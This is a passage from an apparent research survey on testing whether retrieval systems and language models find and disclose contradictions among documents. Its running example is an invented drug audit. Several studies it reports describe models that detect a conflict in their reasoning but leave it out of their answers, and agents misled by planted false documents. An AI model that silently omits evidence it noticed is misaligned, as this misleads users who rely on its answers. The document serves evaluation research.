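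A model judge can recognise a paraphrase. The tester gives it the output and an answer key, then asks a separate question about each of the four outcomes. The key should contain the two conflicting statements, their sources and the correct conclusion. Asking the judge only to check the output against the source text is riskier. In one experiment in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges with the reference text accepted all 300 clean claims but also 42 of 300 corrupted ones. The corrupted claims included an extra statement that the reference text didn't address, so nothing in the text contradicted it. An earlier version of the paper reported an error rate of zero because a simulation used the correct labels in place of the judges' decisions.

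Presentation also affects judges' scores. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that adds annotations to its answers. When the researchers removed the annotations, a model judge's correctness scores fell by 2.2–2.5%. Some of the drop may reflect lost information rather than a bias toward tidy formatting, but the researchers allowed for the drop when comparing their system with others. The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest showing the judge only the finished report, without the model's account of how carefully it checked its sources. Such accounts hardly affected their two frontier models, both versions of Claude Opus, but did affect the three open-weight models.

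The tester should also make sure that the judge receives the whole text. According to *Contradiction Error Taxonomy and Truncation Confound Analysis*, a supplement to a preprint on automated verification, truncation removed the contradiction from the input in 7 of 23 contradictory cases and left only a fragment in 2 more. Those seven cases would count as failures of judgment even though no judge could have found the missing contradictions.

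Judge errors distort low rates the most. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real disclosures and wrongly credits 5% of the other outputs. If the true disclosure rate is 35%, the measured rate will also be about 35%, because the errors nearly cancel out. If the true rate is 5%, the measured rate will be about 9%. On clean controls with no false alarms, it will be 5%. A tester who expects few outputs to disclose a contradiction from a lone document therefore needs a judge with very few false positives, and has to measure its false-positive rate on outputs that people have already scored.

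Human readers are the usual standard for that check, but they miss contradictions too. In *Contradiction recall ladder data*, another supplement to the same preprint, a person who reviewed 23 known contradictions with the evidence at hand identified 13. The language models listed with that result found between one and five, but the comparison is unfair because they had to search the full set of cases without knowing which were contradictory. Scoring a four-paragraph report against an answer key is easier than either task. Even so, two people should score the same sample without knowing which runs had planted contradictions.

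Researchers often report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For AmbigDocs, a dataset of questions about different people or places with the same name, two annotators who classified 125 model outputs reached a kappa of 0.85. An automatic method reached 0.83 against human labels on 500 outputs. A model judge with a similar score would agree with people nearly as much as people agree with each other.

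### ConflictScore

ConflictScore, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, needs no answer key. It works in three steps:

1. A model splits the report into small factual claims.
2. A model compares each claim with each source document separately, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
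3. A program calculates two scores from the labels. ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims with at least one supporting and at least one contradicting document. ConflictScore-Ratio takes, for each claim, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict it, and averages this over all claims.

Lower scores are better. For the response described earlier, in which four of six claims had documents on both sides, the count score is 0.67 and the ratio score is 0.38.

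To validate the method, Liu and colleagues combined five existing sets of examples into a benchmark of 2,293 claims, 1,280 of them with conflicting evidence. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.94. With GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 0.93 and 0.94. Liu and colleagues then examined 50 of the method's errors. In 28, the benchmark's label was wrong, and in another 11, the source document contradicted itself.

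The overall false-alarm rates were 2% to 5%, but most of the clean examples pair a claim with one supporting document and two random documents on other subjects, which makes a false alarm unlikely. On the clean examples from ConflictingQA, which consists of real web pages on disputed questions, the rate was 16% with Gemini, 14% with GPT and 29% with Claude. There were only 79 of these examples, but they are closer to what a user would retrieve.

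The validation also stops at the second step. It shows that the method can usually detect whether a claim has evidence on both sides, but it does not test whether human readers would find lower-scoring reports more candid about conflicts.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the flags are useful. Liu and colleagues gave them back to models that had answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and asked for new answers. Among the flagged questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed 3% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 37% of its wrong answers. Part of this gain may come just from having a second attempt.

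The method would have more difficulty with a single contradictory document among 201. Each claim needs 201 comparisons, so a report with ten claims needs 2,010. If the model wrongly labelled a supporting document as contradictory just 1% of the time, a claim with 200 supporting documents would have an 87% chance of at least one such error, assuming errors are independent. Most well-supported claims would then look disputed, even in a clean control. Comparing each claim with all the documents at once would need only one comparison per claim, but Liu and colleagues warn that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details, which is the failure the test is meant to measure.

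The scores can also penalise a report for disclosing the conflict. Suppose a report makes ten claims, one of which is that serious adverse events were equally common in both groups. 200 documents support that claim and the auditor's report contradicts it. The count score is 0.1, but the ratio score is only 0.0005 because one document barely affects it. If the model adds a sentence saying that an audit found 41 patients with serious events, and the judge reads this as a separate claim about the number of patients, one document supports the new claim and 200 contradict it. The count score rises to 0.18 and the ratio score to 0.09, so the more candid report does worse on both. If the model had put both figures in one sentence, and the first step had kept that sentence whole, all 201 documents would have counted as supporting it.

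Liu and colleagues asked three models for reports on 100 disputed subjects. When the models were given detailed instructions to attribute claims and note conflicts, Qwen3-32B's count score rose from 0.54 to 0.56 (higher is worse), and the scores of GPT-5.4 mini and nano barely improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that the instructions led models to write separate one-sided claims ("A reports X; B reports Y"), each of which counted against a report that was balanced as a whole.

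A report could also get a perfect score of 0 by leaving out the disputed subject. ConflictScore is therefore better suited to finding overconfident claims in collections whose contradictions are unknown. A tester who planted the audit already knows the contradiction and can ask a judge directly whether the report mentions the audit.

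## Whether the contradicting document is found

The auditor's report can affect the summary only if it reaches the model. In RAG, the search step scores each passage against the question and keeps the few with the highest scores, often five or ten. A system that picked ten of the 201 tarvexin documents at random would include the auditor's report about 5% of the time. A real search step could do better or worse, because it favours passages that resemble the question. If the user asks "Is tarvexin safe for adults with high blood pressure?", many of the 200 reports will have a sentence that nearly repeats those words, while the auditor's report discusses hospital admissions and how staff coded them.

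### Ranking by resemblance

Most systems rank passages by keywords, embeddings or both. BM25, the usual keyword formula, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the query, with more points for rarer words and a correction for passage length. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, and ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. It can match "high blood pressure" to "hypertension", which BM25 cannot.

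Embeddings mostly capture what a passage is about. "Tarvexin increased serious adverse events" and "Tarvexin did not increase serious adverse events" are about the same thing, so their embeddings are close together. An analyst who searches for evidence that tarvexin is harmful may get a page of reports stating that it is not.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark, CoverageBench-Negate, to test whether the contradicting document is found. The benchmark was built from 284 search topics, each with a list of short claims that a complete answer should cover and the documents that support each claim. A model wrote the negation of each claim, found the passage in a supporting document that backed the original, and rewrote only that passage to support the negation. In one document, a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return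 to normal" was changed to say that it "often remains elevated". This produced 63,372 pairs of nearly identical documents that disagree on one point.

The researchers then compared the scores each retriever gave to the two versions. A retriever that could not distinguish the versions would score the original higher about half the time. On the smallest edits, which changed less than 2% of the characters, BM25 scored the original higher in 83.9% of pairs. Two dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, did so in 58.1% and 56.3%. BM25's figure fell to about 61% for the largest edits, while the dense retrievers stayed fairly close to chance at every edit size.

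Keyword search is not necessarily better at finding contradictions. BM25 has no access to meaning, and its score changes only if an edit adds or removes a query word or alters the document's length. It also scores the original higher, so the contradicting version tends to rank lower. Dense retrievers rank the two about equally, which gives the contradicting version an even chance of ranking above the original. They also brought both versions into the first 1,000 results more often, with Qwen3 doing so for 74% of the pairs and BM25 for 46%.

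Abrishamchian and colleagues added the edited documents to the collection and the negated claims to the list of claims that the search results should cover. On a measure that rewards covering new claims near the top of the results, BM25's score then fell by 16.8%, while the two dense retrievers' scores fell by 22.3% and 24.5%. The share of claims covered in the first 20 results fell by similar amounts for all three, between 21.4% and 23.6%. Some loss was inevitable because the number of claims nearly doubled while the number of results stayed at 20.

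Some of the pairs are flawed. Two people checked 120 of them, and one judged the negation a genuine contradiction in 90% of cases, the other in 78%. They disagreed more about whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim (88% and 58%), so some edited documents may contradict themselves.

A near-twin is also easy to find by search in one respect, because it shares almost all its text with a document that supports a claim on the topic and so will usually be relevant to the query too. The auditor's report has no near-twin among the 200 documents.

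### Searching for disagreement

Ordinary search doesn't look for disagreement, so a system could search for it separately. TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made this a task in 2025. According to *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, teams received 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions. For each sentence, they had to search 26.8 million PubMed abstracts and return up to three that contradicted it, followed by up to three that supported it.

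The systems were much better at finding support than contradictions. With a model as judge, the best run had an F1 score of 15.67 out of 100 on contradictions and 53.41 on support. Another run scored 58.87 on support and zero on contradictions.

These scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 194 sentences have a contradicting abstract. One sentence says that melatonin and another hormone "might help as well" in lowering cortisol, which few abstracts could flatly contradict. A perfect system might have scored well below 100. A planted-contradiction test avoids this problem because the tester knows that a contradicting document exists.

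*Contradiction-Aware Grounded QA System for TREC 2025 BioGen* (Sahoo, Gagan N. and colleagues) describes one of the better entries. The team developed it on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with abstracts labelled as supporting or contradicting them. They scored each version by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the first correct result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. On the 64 contradicted claims, BM25 followed by a classifier scored 0.109. The final version scored 0.750 after searching deeper and keeping only sentences with a negative phrase, such as "no evidence of", before classifying them.

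The same filter with dense retrieval scored 0.766, so the filter probably accounts for most of the gain. Sahoo and colleagues chose BM25 because it was better at finding support and because a dense index of PubMed would have needed too much computing power. They also reworded the query in 25 negative forms, such as "fails to show", and ran a dense search on each. That version scored only 0.023, but the researchers think this was because it also used a different formula to rank results.

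Their system scored 8.57 on contradictions at TREC, second among the teams. In a human evaluation of eight runs on ten questions, 5% of the documents it returned as contradictions were real contradictions. The best run reached 8.33%, and three runs scored zero.

A filter for negative phrases would also miss the tarvexin audit, because the sentence "Staff recorded 23 hospital admissions as dizziness or fatigue" overturns the safety claim but contains no negative words.

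### Agents that search for themselves

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again, so one bad query matters less. But it can also stop too early, for example when it finds a document that seems to settle the question.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks. One asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single true document gives the answer, so the agent has to look up the suppliers' codes in a directory, match them to certificate records, and compare scheduled and actual arrival times. These records lead to Brindle Components, as does a second chain of records from the accounts and gate logs.

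The researchers run every task twice, adding one false document the second time, in this case a short trade-magazine review stating that Orison Fabrication met both conditions. The question and the true records stay the same, so the first run is a control. Both runs also include a large shared set of background documents. Each search returns five documents, with up to 512 tokens from each, and the agent has up to 100 rounds.

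| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model got right in the clean run. Qwen3-32B could rarely do the tasks even in that run, so its small drop is not a sign of robustness. The problem also occurs in a different agent, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

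GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. It collected a complete chain of records in 16 of the 100 tasks instead of 45. It always retrieved at least one true record, so its search had usually started correctly. A complete chain is a strict standard, because GPT-5.4 answered about 82% of the clean tasks correctly but completed a chain in only 45%.

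### Obtaining a refutation and using it

There are two ways for an agent to end up with the false answer. It may never find the evidence against it, or it may find that evidence and give the false answer anyway. *DRNOISE* separates them with a formula:

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

The agent gives the planted false answer with probability d and, with probability r, obtains a refutation before it stops searching. It gives the false answer with probability δ₀ if it has no refutation and δ₁ if it has one.

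Suppose an agent obtains a refutation in 30% of runs, and gives the false answer 95% of the time without one and 40% of the time with one. Then d is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 78.5%. If the agent never ignored a refutation it had found, δ₁ would be 0 and d would still be 66.5%. If it instead searched longer and obtained a refutation in 80% of runs, d would fall to 51%. With both improvements, d would fall to 19%.

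Evidence can refute the false answer without establishing the right one. For example, one late shipment rules out Orison Fabrication but doesn't show that Brindle Components is the right supplier. Finding a refutation may still take several searches, and the agent can stop before any of them. In the simplest case, every search makes progress and the agent gives the false answer whenever it stops early. If the refutation takes m searches and the agent has probability s of stopping before each one, the probability of the false answer is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. With four searches and a 20% chance of stopping before each, the agent gives the false answer 59% of the time. Allowing more searches would not help, because the agent stops by choice.

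The researchers did not estimate r, δ₀ or δ₁ for the real agents, but some of their other experiments bear on these quantities. Those experiments used a single baseline run, in which GPT-5.4 answered 81 tasks correctly without the false document and 12 with it. When the researchers gave the model all the records for a task at once, with no searching, it answered all 100 tasks correctly. When they added the false document to those records, it answered 91 correctly and gave the false answer on 8. In the baseline run, the false answer had replaced a correct one on 68 tasks. The model missed only 9 tasks when it had all the records and the false document, so it must have answered at least 59 of those 68 correctly. GPT-5.4 could therefore usually use the records once it had them, although removing the search changes more than what evidence the model has.

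The traces, or step-by-step logs, show that an agent can fail in both ways. The researchers examined three in which GPT-5.4 had been right without the false document and wrong with it:

- **No refutation.** Asked for a code name, the agent searched twice and got the same five documents both times. The four true records were consistent with both the correct name and the false one, and it gave the false one. In the clean run, it had searched four times.
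- **A refutation, but not enough to settle the answer.** The agent had to find a branch whose storage battery was online in June. A record showed that the battery at the false branch was under maintenance, but the agent chose that branch.
- **A refutation and the correct answer.** In another supplier task, the records it retrieved ruled out the false supplier, whose shipment was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. They also identified the right one. The agent saw the late arrival twice and still named the false supplier, after nine searches instead of the five in the clean run.

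More searching would not have helped in the last case. The researchers chose these traces to illustrate the different failures, so the traces do not show how common each failure is.

### Telling the agent to check

The researchers also tried adding instructions to the prompt. A general instruction to verify the answer against the retrieved documents, and not to stop at the first plausible one, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12 to 28 out of 100. A more specific instruction warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to follow the underlying records if they disagreed. This raised accuracy to 67. A third version, which required at least two such records before answering, reached 64.

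The last two instructions almost describe the planted contradiction, as the researchers acknowledge. A user who doesn't know what is wrong with a collection is more likely to write something like the first instruction. Still, the model did better with the same tools when its instructions changed, which shows that many of the failures came from how the agent approached the task.

The false document had an advantage partly because it stated its answer plainly. When the researchers replaced one of the two true chains with a report that stated the correct answer, accuracy rose from 12 to 63. Presenting the false claim as an official audit instead of a trade review made almost no difference. A hedged post on an anonymous forum misled the agent less often, but still did so on more than half of the tasks the agent had got right.

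### One false document in a long report

In DRNoise, the agent gives a short answer, but a long report has more room to mention a doubtful claim without endorsing it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on 100 research questions with two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report as a failure only if it adopted the false conclusion, not if it merely quoted or disputed it.

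With no false document, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did on average. Adding more raised the average only slightly, to between 58% and 61% with two to five. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three, but it received the documents as local files, so this did not test whether its web search would find them.

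The 0% in the control is unsurprising. One of the false conclusions is that a chemistry program called Gaussian 23 has a new keyword for handling electric fields, which 92% of research groups in the area have adopted. No system would invent that by chance. The example also differs from a planted contradiction in that the search results may contain nothing that contradicts the claim, because web pages about the program don't normally list the keywords it lacks. In DRNoise, by contrast, a refutation was always available.

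Zhu and colleagues also separated how often an agent retrieved a false document from how often it then adopted its conclusion. In the main comparison, with up to three false documents, WebThinker running on Intern-S1-Pro retrieved at least one on 72% of the questions and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those cases, or 55% overall. On Qwen3.5, the same agent retrieved one more often, on 98% of the questions, but adopted the conclusion in only 51% of those cases, for a similar overall rate of 50%. If the lone document had been true, the agent running on Intern-S1-Pro would have missed it on more than a quarter of the questions.

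When the false documents arrived in the first search results, 40.5% of reports adopted their conclusion. This rose to 85.5% when the documents arrived after the last search, just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that sees a false claim early can still find better evidence, which fits the stopping model in *DRNOISE*. A document's position in a list of results had little effect.

The models could recognise these documents as misleading when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with search tools had each checked it and classified it as misleading. All three models that later wrote the reports were among those five. Asking DeerFlow to verify its evidence reduced adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. That instruction also includes a warning to be wary of poorly corroborated claims, which could make the agent less likely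 to accept a true document that no other document supports.

### When the lone document is true and obscure

In both of these studies, the lone contradicting document is false, on topic and easy to read. GPT-5.4 retrieved it in all 100 DRNoise tasks. A true document that settles the question could be much harder to find. For example, the tarvexin audit might be an appendix titled "Source-data verification, sites 3 to 9", with the 23 miscoded admissions spread over several tables.

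Keyword search was poor at finding the true records in DRNoise, which are indirect and don't repeat the words of the question, although it had separated near-twins best in CoverageBench-Negate. When the researchers replaced dense retrieval with BM25, a keyword search method, GPT-5.4's accuracy without the false document fell from 81 to 23 out of 100 because BM25 found far fewer of these records. When the false document was added to the 23 tasks the model had answered correctly, BM25 retrieved it every time, and the model gave the false answer every time.

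The tarvexin case reverses the roles in DRNoise. Its 200 reports state plainly that the drug is safe, while the auditor's finding may take several steps to piece together. An agent that stops at the first plain answer would miss the audit, though neither study tested this prediction. The proportions also differ, since DRNoise has one plain false statement against two chains of true records and the tarvexin collection has 200 plain statements against one document.

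To test how much obscurity matters, a tester could write two versions of the audit with the same facts, one titled "Tarvexin more than doubled serious adverse events" and the other the appendix with its tables. The tester would run the same agent with each version and log whether it retrieved the audit. If it retrieved the first version in 95% of runs and the second in 20%, it could disclose the contradiction in at most 20% of runs with the second, however well the model handled the documents it received.

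## Whether a model mentions a contradiction it has read

Suppose the search step has worked, and the model's input contains both the auditor's report and the reports it contradicts. The user asks whether tarvexin is safe and doesn't mention conflicts. The model can still fail to detect the contradiction, or detect it and leave it out of the answer. Östling and Kurfalı, whose needles give two surnames for one invented person, measured how often models both detect and mention the contradiction when they answer an ordinary question.

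### Two names for one job

Their collections consist of real news articles, originally in English and machine-translated into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Short collections have about 1,000 words, and long ones have about 25,000 words from up to 34 articles. Two articles in each collection contain a planted sentence. In one collection, John Delcroft, "the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax", praises an album cover in one article, while John Ashwren, described as holding the same role, mourns a songwriter in another. Other collections give two names for a newspaper's editor, a company's chief executive or an organisation's chairman. The two planted sentences are usually in different languages, and the remaining articles are a random mix of the same two languages.

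The researchers then asked 12 models who held the job, putting each question in all five languages. Each model received 2,400 queries for each collection length, not counting those on single-language collections. GPT-5.2 never gave both names on the short collections and did so in 13 queries on the long ones. GPT-5 mini did best on the short collections, giving both names in 23 queries, or about 1%. Together, the 12 models gave both names in 85 of 28,800 queries on the short collections and 27 of 28,800 on the long ones. The pattern was much the same for single-language collections.

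Some of the smaller models had trouble finding any answer in the long collections. Yi-1.5, for example, gave neither name in 1,316 of its 2,400 queries. GPT-5.2 gave neither name in only two queries, so it could find a name, but that doesn't show that it noticed the other.

A program counted a conflict as detected if both names appeared in the output. This is closer to measuring retention than disclosure, but the rates are so low that the difference hardly matters. The planted pairs are also not strictly contradictory, since two people can edit a newspaper jointly, but a good answer would still mention both people.

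### What the prompt allowed

The prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name," so a model could mention both names only by violating the instruction. The researchers included this instruction to imitate a user who wants only a name, but it makes the experiment a poor test of what a model would write in a report.

They therefore repeated part of the experiment without that sentence. The table compares the results, with single-language collections included in both columns.

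| Model and collection length | Both names, with the sentence | Both names, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 of 3,000 | 1,113 of 3,000 (37%) |
| GPT-5 nano, 1,000 words | 1 of 3,000 | 367 of 3,000 (12%) |
| GPT-5 nano, 25,000 words | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 (0.4%) |

Östling and Kurfalı correctly stress that a large majority of the conflicts still went unmentioned. But changing only the answer format took GPT-5.2 from almost never giving both names to giving them in more than a third of queries. Its score of zero therefore reflects how it follows instructions more than how it reads. In the same researchers' 2025 study of conflicting needles, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did flag conflicts in a 50-item trial, which also suggests that models can mention the contradictions they read.

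A freer format didn't help GPT-5 nano much when the collection was long. We don't know whether the same is true of GPT-5.2, because the researchers didn't run it on the long collections without the sentence. Of the missing results, this one would matter most for the tarvexin case, where the collection is about a million tokens long.

A second objection is that the researchers used the lowest effort setting for models that can reason at length before answering. They chose it to keep these models comparable with the others and because computing budgets for information retrieval are typically limited. They acknowledge that their findings may not hold at the highest setting.

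Other tests have similar restrictions. Liu and colleagues gave models TruthfulQA questions together with web pages and told them to answer with a single letter, (A) or (B). This format can show which side a model takes, but it doesn't allow the model to mention a contradiction.

### Which language wins

Because the models nearly always gave only one name, Östling and Kurfalı could test whether their choice depended on language. They ran each two-language collection twice, swapping the languages of the two planted sentences and the articles around them. If a model answers "Delcroft" when the sentence naming him is in English and "Ashwren" when the languages are reversed, it has chosen the name in the English sentence both times.

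Models consistently passed over Russian. On the long collections, GPT-5 mini picked the English sentence both times in 93 of its English–Russian comparisons and the Russian one in 4. The models had no comparable trouble finding names in all-Russian collections, so poor Russian doesn't explain this. On the long collections, models also generally preferred Chinese, though the evidence that they preferred it to Turkish was weak. GPT-5.2 instead favoured English over the other four languages, by 273 comparisons to 29. Models from China and from Western countries had broadly similar preferences, somewhat stronger in the Chinese models.

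The language of the question also affected which sentence Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, picked. In the comparisons where language decided the choice, it picked the Russian sentence every time when the question was in Russian and 2% of the time when the question was in English.

Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decided the answer at least 90% of the time, but they appear to have used the wrong total. They compare 97, the highest count for any pair of languages, with 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten pairs together. Each pair has only 120, so language decided about 81% of GPT-5 mini's English–Russian comparisons. Across all ten pairs, swapping the languages changed GPT-5.2's answer in 54% of comparisons. Chance could account for many of those changes, since a model that picked names at random would switch half the time, but random picking would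 not favour English over Russian by 93 to 4.

If the tarvexin auditor had written in Russian and everyone else in English, a model might therefore be less likely to use the audit, even though it could read Russian well.

### When the prompt asks for contradictions

Detection rates are much higher when finding contradictions is the task. Gokul and colleagues studied models as "context validators", which check retrieved documents for conflicts before another model answers from them. They gave each model sets of documents and asked whether each set contained conflicting information, yes or no. In 491 sets, one document contradicted itself. Another 356 had a pair of documents that contradicted each other, and 320 had a conditional contradiction, like the one about the Smiths' holidays. The rest had no contradictions.

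Claude 3 Sonnet recognised 30% of the contradictory sets, and 57% when the prompt also told it to think step by step. Its false-alarm rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, was about 5% in both cases. Its sensitivity (d′) therefore rose from about 1.1 to 1.8, meaning it became better at telling contradictory sets from clean ones, not just more likely to report a conflict.

The same instruction reduced Llama 3.3 70B's detection rate from 54% to 20%. Its false-alarm rate also fell, from about 8% to less than 1%, and its d′ did not fall. Much of the drop in detection therefore looks like the result of a stricter threshold for reporting contradictions, although Gokul and colleagues treat it as a loss of performance.

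Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to find. Claude 3 Sonnet, thinking step by step, recognised 83% of them but only 45% of the self-contradictions. Conditional contradictions were also harder, but some of those items may be faulty, as the annotators' results suggested. Most of the models did better when the planted statement contradicted the most important sentence in a document rather than the least important one. This is mildly encouraging for a decisive item such as the tarvexin audit, which contradicts the main claim of the other reports. All four models are several generations old.

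A high detection rate can come with many false alarms. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ContraDoc, which contains 442 consistent documents and 449 with one inconsistent sentence each. With a direct prompt, GPT-4o flagged 76% of the inconsistent documents but also 40% of the consistent ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.0, close to Claude 3 Sonnet's without step-by-step reasoning, although GPT-4o's detection rate was more than twice as high. The two studies used different documents, so the models can't be ranked from these results.

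Lovering, Ebner and colleagues set a harder task in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025). Financial experts edited real documents to make parts of them disagree, for example by changing a figure so that a column no longer added up to its total. They varied the distance between the conflicting passages and placed them in tables, in text or in both. The dataset, FIND, has 500 documents, including company filings, bond disclosures and non-fiction books. Half are longer than about 60 pages, or 35,000 tokens. The model has to return every inconsistency it can find, and its score is the share of the planted ones it identifies.

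GPT-5 identified 64% of the planted inconsistencies and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61%. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), a page from the company that built FIND, adds results for newer models. GPT-5.5 identified 76% and GPT-5.4 mini 67%. Performance was worse on longer documents. GPT-5.5 found 92% of the inconsistencies in fairly short reports from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but only 60% in bond disclosures.

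FIND has no true clean control because the original documents already contain errors. Financial experts examined inconsistencies that GPT-5 had reported but nobody had planted, and judged more than half of them to be real. About a third were neither real nor close enough to be useful. An editor could use these reports but would have to check each one by hand. FIND also tests only for contradictions within a single document, so it doesn't measure whether a model can compare one document with 200 others.

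### Ability and default behaviour

The median FIND document is about as long as one of Östling and Kurfalı's long collections. GPT-5.5 found 76% of the contradictions in FIND, while GPT-5.2 gave both names in 0.5% of queries on the long collections. Asking the model to look for contradictions may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also differ in the model, type of contradiction, reasoning effort and answer format, any of which could account for part of it.

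A fair comparison would change only the request. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, came close to this, but with conflicting instructions instead of conflicting documents. They told five small and medium-sized models to adopt two opposed roles at once, such as a buyer and a seller, and gave neither role priority. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether the roles were compatible. When given an ordinary task to do in those roles, they stated the conflict in 22% of responses, hinted at some tension in another 36%, and didn't acknowledge it in the remaining 42%.

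The gap appeared in all five models and was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, which acknowledged the conflict in nearly every direct check but rarely while doing a task. The 72% has no matching false-alarm rate because all eight pairs of roles were in conflict. A contradiction between roles may also seem less worth mentioning than one between documents. A user who asks for advice on a price has little use for a sentence about the difficulty of being both buyer and seller, whereas a sentence about an audit that found 23 miscoded hospital admissions could change a decision.

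Even where asking about contradictions makes a large difference, it doesn't show that the model had noticed the conflict before it was asked. The model may have looked for an answer, found one and never compared it with anything else. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), for example, tests open-weight models with contradictory premises followed by an ordinary true-or-false question. The correct response is to point out that the premises are inconsistent. Five instruction-tuned models never did so, apparently because they treated the task as an ordinary chain of reasoning to complete. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still unreliable.

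*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models sometimes notice a conflict without mentioning it. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five could usually answer correctly without help. The researchers added a document supporting a wrong answer and asked the models to choose an answer and justify it in two to four sentences. That left room to mention the conflict, but only about a third of the responses did. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often.

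The researchers also examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in this reasoning than in their answers, so in some runs they had detected it but left it out of the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned conflicts more often in its answers than in its reasoning, so a tester can't assume that a model missed a conflict because its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

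All five models were much more likely to keep the correct answer when they flagged the contradiction. But Gemini and the Qwen models sometimes flagged it and still adopted the document's wrong answer, which is a failure at the fifth stage. Models accepted the false documents for psychology questions most often and flagged them least often. If the same is true of conflicts between documents, models will be least likely to warn users about the contradictions that most often lead to wrong answers.

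In Luo and colleagues' test, the document contradicted something the model already knew. A model reading about tarvexin has no prior knowledge of the drug, so it can find the contradiction only by comparing the documents. The conflict could therefore be harder to notice, but it could also be easier to report, because the model would be describing a disagreement between two sources instead of disputing what the user had given it.

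The results suggest that recent models can find many contradictions in a text of moderate length but often don't mention them by default. How often they mention them depends heavily on the request. The change in GPT-5.2's results when the format instruction was removed is hard to explain as a change in ability, and Luo and colleagues found conflicts in the reasoning that were missing from the answers. But even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in 63% of queries. Nobody has established how many of those failures came from not noticing the second name and how many from not reporting it.

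For tarvexin, a tester could run the same 201 documents with two prompts, one asking only whether the drug is safe and the other also asking whether the sources conflict. Suppose the model mentioned the audit in 10% of runs with the first prompt and 70% with the second, with few false alarms on the clean controls. At least 60 percentage points of the shortfall with the first prompt would be due to what the prompt asked, not a fixed limit on what the model could detect. A follow-up question after the first answer would not show whether the model had already noticed the audit, because the documents would still be in its context and it might find the conflict only when asked.

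## Question-answering datasets with conflicting evidence

A tester who invents tarvexin and writes all 201 documents also decides what the conflict looks like. Testers can use question-answering datasets to see how models handle conflicts that nobody wrote for a test. To build most of these datasets, researchers take a question such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?", collect web pages that already disagree about it, and label which answer each page supports. For others, a model writes many conflicting texts. Both kinds give a tester hundreds or thousands of questions with labelled answers.

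### Three datasets from 2024

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduced ConflictingQA, which Liu and colleagues later used to test ConflictScore. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and the researchers searched Google for pages on both sides. The version for Llama 2 has 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. The model reads one paragraph that supports "yes" and one that supports "no", about 730 words in all, and has to choose an answer. Each paragraph gets a *win rate*, the share of its pairings in which the model gives the answer that paragraph supports, and neither answer is treated as correct.

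Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding an opening line identifying the question a paragraph addressed raised its win rate substantially, while adding scientific references had no effect or lowered it. The tarvexin audit would be at a disadvantage here, as it is in retrieval.

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) introduces QACC, a dataset of 1,510 factual questions, each with a single correct answer and up to ten snippets retrieved from Google. Snippets counted as conflicting if reading them one at a time gave different answers, which is a looser standard than contradiction. About a quarter of the questions had conflicting snippets. When told to answer in as few words as possible, a GPT-4o model matched the correct answer exactly on 43% of these questions and 54% of the others. The conflicts may not explain the whole difference,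 because the two groups contain different kinds of question. For example, "how" questions produced conflicts about twice as often as "who" questions.

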